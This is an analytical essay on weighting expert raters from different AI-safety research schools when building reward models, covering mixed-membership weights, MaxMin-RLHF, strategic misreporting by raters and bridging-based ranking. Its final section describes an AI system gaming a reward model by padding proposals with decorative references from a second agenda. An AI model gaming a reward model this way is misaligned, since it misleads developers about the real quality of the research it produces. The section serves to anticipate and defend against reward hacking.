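If the developer estimates the schools' typical scores for a proposal by least squares, we can calculate how much each person contributes. Least squares finds the scores for A and B whose blends come closest to the ten actual ratings. On the ten-person panel, each pure B rater has a weight of 0.41 in the estimate for school B, each even blend has 0.19, and each pure A rater has −0.03. The A raters' weight is negative because half of each blend's score is modeled as coming from school A, and the A raters' scores are used to subtract that part.

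If the developer then averages the two profiles equally, the overall weights are 0.0625 for each pure A rater, 0.125 for each blend and 0.1875 for each pure B rater. These differ slightly from the weights in the formula above because "equal weight per school" has two meanings. The formula averages the people in each school, and a third of school B's total membership comes from people who are half in A. If pure B raters approve A's favourites 10% of the time and even blends approve them 50% of the time, school B's average is 23%, whereas averaging profiles uses the pure B rate of 10%. A developer who trains one reward head per school and averages the heads is averaging profiles, perhaps unintentionally.

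As in the basketball study, a profile can be more extreme than any real person. Suppose the panel's two strongest B supporters each have only an 80% share in school B and approve 26% of A's favourites. The model would still describe a pure B rater who approves 10% of them, and weighting the schools equally would give this imaginary person half the total weight. Zabala and Pascual likewise note that perhaps no respondent represents a factor perfectly. When a profile is more extreme than everyone on the panel, averaging the panel members' scores is safer, because it uses only scores that somebody gave.

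### Serving the worst-off school

Another way to protect a small school is to train the AI system to satisfy whichever school is least satisfied. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) presents an early method of this kind. The method assigns each rater wholly to the group whose reward model best predicts her choices, retrains each group's model on its members' choices, and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. Training then repeatedly finds the group whose model gives the AI system's outputs the lowest reward and adjusts the system to raise that reward.

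Chakraborty and colleagues simulated raters by giving GPT-4 different preferences to follow. When one group outnumbered the other by ten to one, a single reward model predicted 72% of the majority's choices but only 42% of the minority's. With 60 raters split evenly between two groups, their method had sorted everyone correctly after four rounds. None of these raters combined the two groups' preferences, so the result doesn't show how the method would treat Noor.

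In principle, a researcher whose views blend two schools may not need a separate group to represent her. If Noor's reward is the average of the two schools' rewards, it can never be lower than both, so she is never the worst off, and adding a group for researchers who blend the schools evenly would leave the training goal unchanged. This argument doesn't cover the opinions that Noor shares with neither school, such as her doubts about small-model experiments.

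In practice the method puts a bridging researcher in one of the groups, and her choices change that group's reward model. Suppose pure raters prefer their own school's kind of proposal 90% of the time, and raters who blend the two schools evenly have no preference. A reward model trained on six pure A raters and two blends then learns an 80% preference for A's kind, which lowers the reward gap from 2.20 points to 1.39. If each school gives 0 to the kind of proposal it dislikes, each A-type proposal earns 1.39 from school A and each B-type proposal earns 2.20 from school B. The worst-off school does best when 61% of the AI system's proposals are of A's kind. If the method puts the blends in B instead, B's gap falls to 0.85 and the best proportion of A-type proposals is only 28%. The system therefore makes more of the proposals preferred by whichever school the blends join, because the smaller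 reward gap makes that school look harder to please.

These percentages also depend on the zero point of each school's reward scale, because adding a constant to one school's rewards can change which school looks worst off without changing any predicted choice. A developer who uses this method has to justify how they align the two scales as well as where they place the blends.

Freedman avoids both problems by using individual reward models as a jury. Each juror's model ranks the candidate outputs, and a voting rule chooses the winner. Noor's shares affect how her model ranks the outputs, but she has one vote like everyone else. The same difficulty can return when the developer picks the jurors. Freedman picked equal numbers at random from each historical period in her experiment. A developer who reserved two of four seats for each school would have to decide which seats Noor could fill.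 In the ten-person panel, counting both blends as members of A would give each a 25% chance of a seat, while counting both as members of B would give each a 50% chance.

### Should a bridging researcher count for more?

Noor can judge both kinds of work, which is one reason to give her more weight than a specialist on proposals outside the specialist's field. An interpretability specialist may not notice that a control proposal repeats an old experiment, and a control specialist may miss the same problem in an interpretability proposal. But a pure member of school A may well be the better judge of A's usual work. Noor's breadth is most useful when the panel compares proposals from different agendas, because she can apply the same standards to both. A developer can use this breadth by asking her to rate more of those proposals, without increasing the weight of each rating.

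Another argument concerns the mistakes that members of a school share. Suppose each rating is the proposal's true quality plus three kinds of error:

rating = quality + *g* × (A's shared error) + (1 − *g*) × (B's shared error) + the rater's own error,

where *g* is the rater's share in A. Suppose also that the errors are unrelated and the two shared errors have the same variance. The shared errors in an even blend's rating then have half the variance of those in a pure rater's rating, because they partly cancel. If the developer could consult only one person and everyone's own error was equally large, a bridging researcher would be the best choice.

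On a panel, she has less of an advantage, because a pure A rater and a pure B rater together cancel errors just as well. The weight that minimises total error is linear in a rater's share, so an even blend's best weight is again midway between those of the two kinds of pure rater. On the ten-person panel, that midpoint is 0.1 if nearly all the error is personal and 0.125 if nearly all of it is shared. The formula's 0.119 is within this range and is exactly right when a school's shared error and a rater's own error have the same variance. The model therefore supports a modest increase over 0.1 for Noor, but a larger one for the pure B raters.

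Noor's membership shares describe her opinions, not how well she knows each field. Someone with equal shares could have a decade of experience in both. People who divide their time may know each field less well, and Noor spent only two years in control, but reducing the weight of all bridging researchers would penalise the knowledgeable ones too. The developer could instead estimate each rater's personal error by asking raters to score some proposals again, then use the same model to adjust everyone's weight. A rater with twice the personal error variance should count half as much as another with the same shares.

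A stronger objection is that a bridging researcher's weight depends on who else is on the panel. With two schools, a researcher split evenly between them gets at least the average weight, and more as the schools become more unequal in size. On a panel of nine pure A raters and one such researcher, she supplies all of school B's average and a little of school A's, so her weight is 0.53, more than the other nine combined. If her share in B were only 0.05, her weight would rise to 0.55. Hard clustering would put all ten raters in one school and give each a weight of 0.1, which is much more sensible.

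These gains come from treating a total membership of half a person, or a twentieth of one, as a complete school, and have nothing to do with how well she judges research. The formula therefore needs a minimum total membership, perhaps two or three people's worth, before a school gets an equal say. If a school falls below that minimum, the developer should recruit more of its members or accept that the panel can't represent it.

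### Pretending to be a blend

If raters know how the developer sets their weights, some could gain by changing their answers. Suppose one of the six pure A raters answers like someone split evenly between the two schools. School A's total membership falls to 6.5, B's rises to 3.5, and the rater's weight rises from 0.071 to 0.110. A pure B rater who did the same would see their weight fall from 0.167 to 0.133, so members of the larger school have an incentive to appear closer to the smaller one.

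An A rater who pretends to be a blend gets extra weight, but she has to side with B on about half of the disputed proposals. We can measure the net effect by A's lead, which is the total weight of the raters who side with A minus the total weight of those who side with B. True blends cancel out on average. If everyone is honest, the lead is 0.095. If the pretender picks at random which proposals to concede, the lead averages 0.099, so she gains almost nothing.

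She gains much more if she chooses which proposals to concede. When she sides with A on the proposals she cares about, A's lead on them is 0.209, more than twice what it is when she rates honestly. On the ones she concedes, the lead falls to about −0.01. A rater who wants to promote one line of research could concede many proposals that don't interest her and support only those that do.

Hard clustering can reward this even more. If the algorithm puts the two blends in school A, a pure A rater has a weight of 0.0625. She could raise it to 0.167 by siding with B on slightly more than half of the disputed proposals, which would move her into the smaller cluster.

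In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) study such behaviour more generally. A method is strategyproof if no rater can get a result she likes better by misreporting her preferences. They prove that neither MaxMin-RLHF nor a method that maximises the raters' average satisfaction is strategyproof. For the second method, they show that a single dishonest rater can make the result almost arbitrarily bad. In their example, a rater who disagrees with everyone else falsely reports a very strong preference about a feature that nobody, including her, cares about. This resembles the A rater's use of proposals that don't matter to her.

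These results describe worst-case behavior by raters, which is unusual among researchers on a small panel. Experts have reputations to protect, and few would bother to calculate their weight. But the stakes are higher if a reward model trained on the panel's ratings directs a large amount of automated research, and a rater who sincerely believes the other school is wasting resources might feel justified in exaggerating a little.

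### Safeguards

A balanced panel is the best protection. With four pure A raters, four pure B raters and two even blends, each rater has a weight of 0.1. An A rater who pretended to be a blend would raise her weight only to 0.101. Balance also removes most of the effect of sorting Noor into the wrong school. If hard clustering put both blends in school A, their weights would fall to 0.083, compared with 0.0625 on the original panel.

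When balance isn't possible, the developer could estimate shares from papers that the raters published before they heard about the panel. The developer could also estimate them from a separate set of test proposals, but these would have to look like all the others. If raters could recognise the test proposals, they could pretend to be blends on those and then answer honestly on the real ones.

Looking for suspicious patterns would also risk accusing honest people. A pretender who supports A on one topic and concedes the rest looks much like Noor, who sincerely applies one school's standards to interpretability and the other's to control. Written reasons could help tell them apart, since it is harder to argue convincingly for a score one doesn't believe.

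The developer could also limit how much the schools can change anyone's weight, for example by averaging the formula's weight with the 0.1 each rater would get under simple averaging. Each pure A rater would then have a weight of 0.086, each blend 0.110 and each pure B rater 0.133, and an A rater would gain half as much by pretending. The smaller school would also get less protection, so how strict to make the limit depends on whether the developer worries more about manipulation or about the majority outvoting everyone else.

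Kleine Buening and colleagues propose using a median, which one extreme report cannot move far. Their method estimates each rater's reward function separately, takes the median across raters for each feature of the outputs, and allows cautiously for uncertainty in the estimates. Under certain assumptions about the available outputs and the data, it is approximately strategyproof and approaches the best possible average satisfaction among raters as the numbers of raters and comparisons grow. They also prove that, without such assumptions, no strategyproof method can guarantee more than 1/*k* of the best possible average satisfaction with *k* raters, or a tenth for a panel of ten.

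But a median does little to protect a small school. On the ten-person panel, the two middle raters on any disputed question are both pure members of A, so the median is A's view, and neither the B raters nor the blends affect it. Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that the raters are representative of the people the AI system should serve, in which case following the majority may be acceptable. But a developer balances schools because the panel may not be representative. Taking a median within each school and then averaging the schools would restore the balance, but the developer would again have to decide how much Noor belongs to each.

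## How research that draws on several agendas is scored

The proposals that raters judge can also combine several agendas. Suppose a team plans to look inside a model for signs that it intends to evade a monitor, and then have attackers try to hide those signs. The plan belongs partly to interpretability and partly to control, so filing it under one agenda would be inaccurate, much as it would be to assign Noor to a single school.

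### Papers with shares in several fields

The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) files its articles by discipline and divides biology into 19 topics. In 2004, Erosheva, Fienberg and Lafferty used a mixed-membership model to compare these labels with the content of the biology articles published from 1997 to 2001. The model sorted content into categories much as a topic model does, using the articles' references and the words in their abstracts but not the official labels.

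Erosheva and Fienberg returned to the question in 2010 with Edoardo Airoldi and others. They needed only slightly more categories than the journal used, but the content of those categories differed substantially. They also concluded that the journal had assigned several categories to only a small fraction of the articles that should have had them. A journal that mostly gives each article one label is doing hard clustering, and here that hid a good deal of mixed work. An article's words and references show what it draws on, but they don't show whether the combination was worthwhile.

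Some applicants state the shares themselves. The Australian Research Council asks them to choose from 1,238 research fields and give each chosen field a percentage, which amounts to a membership vector for the proposal. A common measure of breadth, which Xiang, Romero and Teplitskiy (2025), in *Evaluating interdisciplinary research*, apply to journal submissions, turns such shares into one number:

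breadth = 1 − Σᵢⱼ *s*ᵢⱼ *p*ᵢ *p*ⱼ.

Here *p*ᵢ is the share in field *i*, and *s*ᵢⱼ is the similarity of two fields, from 0 to 1. Work in a single field has a breadth of 0. If interpretability and control had a similarity of 0.2, work split evenly between them would have a breadth of 0.40, and work split 80/20 would have a breadth of 0.26.

A developer could give both raters and proposals shares. Let *g*ₖ be a rater's share in school *k*, *h*ₐ a proposal's share in agenda *a*, and *m*ₖₐ the score that school *k* typically gives to good work on that agenda. The simplest prediction of her rating is then

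rating = Σₖ Σₐ *g*ₖ *h*ₐ *m*ₖₐ.

Suppose school A gives good interpretability proposals a 5 and good control proposals a 1, and school B does the reverse. A proposal split evenly between the agendas then gets a predicted 3 from A, B and every blend of them. Under this formula, a rater's predicted score for a hybrid can never be higher than their score for the better of its two parts alone.

### How reviewers treat work that crosses boundaries

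Broader proposals can do worse in grant competitions. Bromham, Dinnage and Hua (2016), in *Interdisciplinary research has consistently lower funding success*, examined all 18,476 proposals submitted to one Australian funding programme over five years. They scored each from 0 to 1 according to how evenly it was spread over its fields and how far apart those fields were. Their fitted curve gives a single-field proposal a 20.5% chance of funding and a proposal with the maximum score a 14.7% chance.

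The gap remained when Bromham and colleagues allowed for the main field, the number of investigators and the type of institution. It appeared in nearly all fields, so it doesn't arise only because proposals from successful fields do worse when they include less successful ones. But the data can't show whether the reviewers were unfair. Reviewers may have been poorly equipped to judge all parts of a broad proposal, or the broad proposals may have been weaker on average, since people from different fields need time to learn to work together.

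Journal submissions show a more mixed pattern. Xiang and colleagues studied 128,950 manuscripts, including rejected ones, submitted to 62 journals of a physics publisher between 2018 and 2022. They measured the breadth of each manuscript's topic from its title and abstract, and the breadth of its knowledge base from its references.

| One standard deviation more breadth in | Chance of acceptance | Chance that a review is positive |
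|---|---|---|
| Topic | −1.2 percentage points | −0.4 points |
| References | +0.9 points | +0.7 points |

These effects are small and depend on each other. In the model that combines them, one standard deviation of topic breadth lowers the log-odds of acceptance by 0.096 when the references have average breadth, by 0.054 when they are one standard deviation broader than average, and by nothing at about 2.3 standard deviations. Journals that the publisher classed as interdisciplinary showed no penalty for either kind of breadth. Xiang and colleagues also cite work on grants by Seeber and others, in which the penalty was smaller where panels were not organised by discipline. Who judges the research therefore seems to matter, although none of these studies assigned reviewers at random, and author track records are a rough control for manuscript quality.

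Neither study measured how close each reviewer was to the work. Teplitskiy, Acuna and colleagues (2018) did so in *The Social Structure of Consensus in Scientific Review* for 7,981 neuroscience manuscripts submitted to *PLOS ONE*, a journal that tells reviewers to judge only whether the science is valid. They measured closeness by counting steps in the co-author network. A reviewer who had written with one of a manuscript's authors was one step away, a co-author's co-author was two steps away, and everyone else was three or more steps away.

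When Teplitskiy and colleagues compared reviewers of the same manuscript, each step closer to its authors in the network added about 0.11 points on a scale from 1 (reject) to 4 (accept). Their model predicts that the closest reviewers recommend rejection 7.1% of the time and the most distant 20.4%. Favouritism towards friends could explain the closest reviewers' scores, but it explains less well why reviewers two steps away gave scores about 0.09 points higher than those further off, because neither group had much to gain. Teplitskiy and colleagues think it more likely that researchers who are near each other in the network belong to the same school, in the sense that they share views on what counts as valid science.

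That is an inference, since they observed co-authorship and not beliefs. They also can't tell whether near reviewers were too generous or distant ones too harsh. The reviewers disagreed a great deal (their reliability was 0.19, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), but closeness and the reviewers' prominence together explained less than 1% of the variation among reviewers of the same manuscript.

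How reviewers are assigned to hybrid work may matter as much as their leanings. Teplitskiy and colleagues suggest that editors find it harder to place a manuscript that spans boundaries and may send it to poorly matched reviewers. On a panel with few researchers who work across schools, a hybrid proposal can easily end up with raters who each know only half of it.

### Two proposals and ten raters

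The ten-person panel from the discussion of weights had six pure members of school A, two pure members of school B and two members split evenly between the schools, including Noor. Suppose the panel scores a hybrid proposal and a proposal that appeals to only one school.

| | Each pure A rater | Each pure B rater | Each even blend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid proposal | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Single-school proposal | 5 | 1 | 3 |

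The raters who hold the views of a single school find the hybrid proposal acceptable, and the two who mix schools find it excellent. The same ratings produce three outcomes, depending on how the developer combines them.

| Rule | Hybrid | Single-school | Total weight of pure A raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| All raters count equally | 3.40 | 3.80 | 0.60 |
| Equal weight per school, blends in A | 3.25 | 2.75 | 0.375 |
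| Equal weight per school, blends in B | 3.50 | 3.50 | 0.50 |
| Equal weight per school, mixed membership | 3.48 | 3.19 | 0.43 |

The last column explains every change of order. Each pure A rater prefers the single-school proposal by two points, and everyone else prefers the hybrid by two points. The hybrid's lead is therefore 2 × (1 − 2*W*), where *W* is the pure A raters' share of the total weight, so the hybrid scores higher whenever *W* is less than half.

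When all raters count equally, the six pure A raters hold 60% of the weight, and their favourite wins by 0.40. If hard clustering puts the two blends in A, the school gets half the weight, but its pure members share that half with the blends, who disagree with them. The pure A raters then hold only 37.5% of the total weight, and the hybrid wins by 0.50. If the blends are put in B, the pure A raters hold half the weight, which exactly balances everyone else. School A's favourite therefore does better when the blends are put in B than when they are put in A.

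Mixed membership gives the pure A raters a weight of 0.43 and the hybrid proposal a lead of 0.29. Hard clustering would give both proposals the same scores if it put one blend in each school, because the two blends gave identical ratings and their combined weight would not change. If it left out both blends, as analysts using Q methodology might, the proposals would tie at 3.00.

These results don't show that the hybrid deserves to win, because its lead under mixed membership depends on two people's high scores. If they had given it a 4, the lead would have been only 0.05.

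### What a weighted average cannot express

The scores above are averages of the raters' own ratings. A developer who wants to score new proposals needs a model of what each school thinks, and the hybrid complicates that model.

Suppose the developer looks for the two school scores, *a* and *b*, that best explain the hybrid's ten ratings. The model says that pure A raters should give *a*, pure B raters *b*, and even blends (*a* + *b*)/2. Least squares minimises

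6(*a* − 3)² + 2(*b* − 3)² + 2((*a* + *b*)/2 − 5)²,

and the answer is *a* = 3.25 and *b* = 3.75. The model therefore predicts a 3.5 from the two bridging raters, who both gave a 5. It also makes school B look keener than it is, by 0.75 points. The fives pull both school scores up, and B's moves further because only two pure raters hold it in place, against six for A. The single-school proposal causes no such problem, since scores of 5 and 1 reproduce all ten of its ratings exactly.

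More raters would not help, because if pure members of both schools give a proposal a 3, every weighted average of their scores is also a 3. For the same reason, the model could not represent Noor's doubts about small-model experiments. With hybrid work, however, the problem could affect many bridging researchers at once, and on the proposals where a developer most wants their opinion.

A combination of agendas could plausibly be worth more than its parts, because it could produce a result that no single agenda would get. In the plan to detect evasion, an interpretability specialist might see a standard method for reading a model's internal states, applied to one more behaviour, and a control specialist might see an ordinary test of a monitor. Someone who knows both fields might notice that the internal signs could warn of an evasion that leaves no trace in the model's output, and that the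 attackers would test whether the interpretability finding holds up against an opponent.

The fives could also reflect bias. Reviewers at *PLOS ONE* favoured work from their own part of the network, and bridging raters may likewise favour hybrid proposals because they do that kind of work themselves. The ratings alone can't show whether they are doing this or have seen real value in the combination. A developer could ask the two bridging raters to write down what the combination makes possible, show this to some of the pure raters and let them score the proposal again. If their threes rise to fours, the bridging raters had probably seen something real. If they don't, the question stays open, since the pure raters may reject the argument for reasons of their own school. The developer could also include a few proposals that mention two agendas without combining them, since a bridging rater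 who gives these a 5 as well is probably rewarding the mixture itself.

### Keeping the value of the combination

The most economical repair is an interaction term, an extra quantity that matters only when two things occur together. With *g* as the rater's share in school A, the model becomes

rating = *ga* + (1 − *g*)*b* + 4*g*(1 − *g*)*c*.

The product *g*(1 − *g*) is zero for a pure rater and largest for an even blend, and multiplying it by 4 gives an even blend the whole of *c*. The model now fits the hybrid's ratings exactly, with *a* = 3, *b* = 3 and *c* = 2. A rater with a share of 0.8 in one school would add 64% of *c* and give the proposal 4.28.

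But the estimate of *c* depends almost entirely on two people's ratings. If each rater's own error has a standard deviation of one point, the standard error of *c* is about 0.8, so the data would fit anything from roughly 0.4 to 3.6. The developer could cut the standard error to about 0.18 by estimating one shared *c* from 20 hybrid proposals, but a brilliant combination would then get the same bonus as a pointless one. To tell them apart, a reward model would have to predict *c* from each proposal's text, which requires many hybrids rated by people who understand both halves.

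The developer could instead add a third profile for bridging researchers, as though they formed a school. This also fits the ten ratings exactly. It makes sense if the same people agree with one another on many hybrid proposals and their ratings differ from every blend of A and B. On the single-school proposal, though, the bridging researchers gave a 3, as the two-school model predicts, so the third profile adds a parameter there without improving the fit. It also gives two people a third of the total weight if all three schools count equally.

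A simpler course is to keep the raw ratings and use the membership shares only to weight them.

| Method | Hybrid | Single-school |
|---|---|---|
| Two profiles, averaged equally | 3.50 | 3.00 |
| Two profiles with an interaction term, only the profiles averaged | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Two profiles with an interaction term, predictions averaged over the raters | 3.48 | 3.19 |
| Three profiles, averaged equally | 3.67 | 3.00 |
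| Raw ratings with mixed-membership weights | 3.48 | 3.19 |

In the second row, the interaction term improves the fit by moving the blends' enthusiasm out of the school scores and into *c*. If the developer then averages only the two schools' reward heads, the result leaves out that enthusiasm, and the hybrid gets a lower score than it did from the worse-fitting model.

Raw ratings avoid this and don't require a theory of why the blends liked the proposal. They are the best choice for proposals the panel has judged, provided the right people judged them. In TASTE, four of ten raters scored each proposal. If a developer picked four members of this panel at random, there would be a one in three chance that neither blend rated the hybrid, which would then score 3.00 under any of the rules. A panel that wants to judge hybrid work should assign at least one bridging researcher to each such proposal,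 and preferably two, because a single rating of five could be a mistake.

For new proposals, the raw ratings are only training data. A reward model can learn to predict the weighted average directly, without a separate head for each school. A neural network can also learn that some combinations of agendas score higher than their parts, but only if the training set contains enough of these combinations.

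### Approval across a divide

Community Notes, the fact-checking system on the social network X, takes a different approach. Users write notes that add context to posts, other users rate the notes, and an algorithm looks for notes that people with opposing views both find helpful. Ranking items this way is called bridging-based ranking. Wojcik and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, described the original algorithm, and *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) gives its main formula as

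predicted rating = μ + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ · *f*ₙ.

The number μ is the same for every rating, *i*ᵤ is how generous rater *u* tends to be, and *i*ₙ is how helpful note *n* is regardless of anyone's viewpoint. The factors *f*ᵤ and *f*ₙ place the rater and the note on a scale of viewpoints. Their product is positive if both are on the same side of zero and negative if they are on opposite sides. No one defines the sides beforehand. The algorithm finds the numbers that best reproduce a table of who rated what, a method known as matrix factorisation.

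If one side finds a note helpful and the other doesn't, a large *f*ₙ explains the ratings well. If both sides find it helpful, *f*ₙ can't explain their agreement, because it would raise one side's predicted ratings and lower the other's. *Rescuing Counterspeech* (2024) explains that the model then attributes the approval to *i*ₙ. The fitting also penalizes large values five times as heavily for *i*ₙ as for *f*ₙ (0.15 against 0.03), so the algorithm attributes approval to viewpoint where it can. A note earns the label "Currently Rated Helpful" if *i*ₙ reaches 0.40.

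If we ignore the penalties and the differences in generosity, and place pure A raters at +1 on the scale, pure B raters at −1 and even blends at 0, the formula is equivalent to the two-school blend. A proposal's viewpoint-free score, μ + *i*ₙ, is the average of the two schools' scores, and its factor is half the difference between them (A minus B). The single-school proposal gets a score of 3 and a factor of 2, while the hybrid gets 3.5 and −0.25. This simplified version ranks the hybrid first, but it predicts a 3.5 from the two people who gave it a 5.

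The result depends on where zero lies. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) describes zero as the neutral midpoint of the scale, but the algorithm has to estimate it from the ratings. The average position on this panel is 0.4, because most raters belong to A. If zero moved there, the hybrid would score 3.40 and the single-school proposal 3.80, the same scores as if every rater counted equally. The penalty on large rater factors pulls zero towards that average, though the other penalties can pull it elsewhere. A developer who uses the method on a lopsided panel should check that it protects the smaller school.

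Approval from both schools is also different from approval by researchers who bridge them. Suppose all ten raters on the panel give a 4 to a third proposal, to repeat an important experiment. Its viewpoint-free score is 4 and its factor is 0, so it scores well above the hybrid. Both schools approve of the repeat experiment, whereas the two bridging researchers rate the hybrid highly and everyone else gives it middling ratings.

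*Birdwatch* states that a note needs helpful ratings from people with diverse factors to get a high *i*ₙ. People near zero complicate this, because when a rater's factor is 0, the product *f*ᵤ · *f*ₙ is also 0 and her rating affects only the estimates of the note's own score and her generosity. If only the two blends rated a proposal and both gave it a 5, its score would be close to 5 before the penalties, with no evidence that either school likes it. According to *Two Fault Lines*, the version now running on X has further checks, including a minimum number of net helpful ratings and a limit of 0.5 on the size of the note's factor. A developer using an expert panel could require ratings from pure members of both schools before describing a proposal as broadly supported.

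Small panels would cause other problems for the method. The median note in the original data had four ratings, the same number as each TASTE proposal, and *Birdwatch* calls its estimates noisy and under-determined. X uses a one-dimensional scale of viewpoints to avoid fitting noise. The views of three schools may not fit on one line, and a school that disagrees with both others could end up near zero and look neutral.

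A larger doubt is that broad approval may be the wrong aim for research. Community Notes chooses text to show to people who disagree about politics, so a note that only one side accepts has largely failed, but a research proposal can succeed even if half the field dislikes it. Ranking by broad approval would favour repeat experiments and modest extensions over bets that one school finds exciting and another finds misguided. A developer who can fund many proposals might choose some that have support across schools and some that one school backs strongly, and reserve a separate share for hybrids that bridging researchers rate highly.

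### References added for show

Any score that rewards combining agendas gives an AI system an incentive to produce proposals that only appear to combine them. If good hybrids in the training set mention both interpretability and control, a reward model may learn to reward the vocabulary of both. A system trained against that reward could then take an ordinary interpretability proposal and add a paragraph on monitoring, a few citations and a sentence about bridging the two agendas.

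The journal study gives some reason for concern. Broad references were associated with slightly better outcomes. Xiang and colleagues suggest this could be because authors can easily add a reference to signal engagement with a tradition, or because drawing on more fields improves the work. Their data can't separate the two explanations. The data also describe human authors, who have limited time and have reputations to protect, while an AI system in training may try thousands of variations and keep whatever raises its reward.

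Adding a few references from a second agenda can raise a proposal's score substantially, even if the research plan stays the same. Suppose a reward model measures a proposal's share in each agenda by its references and applies the interaction term to proposals as well as raters, so that a proposal with a share *h* in control gets 4*h*(1 − *h*) of the full bonus. If ten control papers are added to an interpretability proposal with 40 references, all from its own agenda, *h* rises to 0.2. The proposal then gets 64% of the bonus, or 1.28 points from a rater split evenly between the schools. This adds about 0.3 points to the ten-person panel's average with mixed-membership weights, slightly more than the hybrid's lead over the single-school proposal.

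Pure raters may not notice when the two halves of a hybrid proposal are unrelated, because each can check only one half and may assume that the other is sound. Bridging researchers are best placed to notice, and this is a stronger reason to consult them on hybrids than any tendency they have to like such work.

A developer can also build the test into the training data. The developer can take single-agenda proposals that the panel has already scored, add decorative references to a second agenda, and train the reward model to give both versions the same score. The developer can also remove the second agenda from an actual hybrid proposal and ask a bridging rater what the project would lose. If the experiments and expected results stay the same, the second agenda was decorative. Scoring a proposal's plan without its reference list would remove the easiest way to inflate the score, which is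 to add citations, but it would also hide some honest evidence about what the work draws on.

These measures only deal with tricks that somebody has thought of, so the developer should keep sending some of the highest-scoring proposals throughout training to bridging researchers who haven't seen the reward model's scores. If the proposals draw on more and more agendas while the researchers' ratings stay flat, the system has probably learned to imitate hybrid work.
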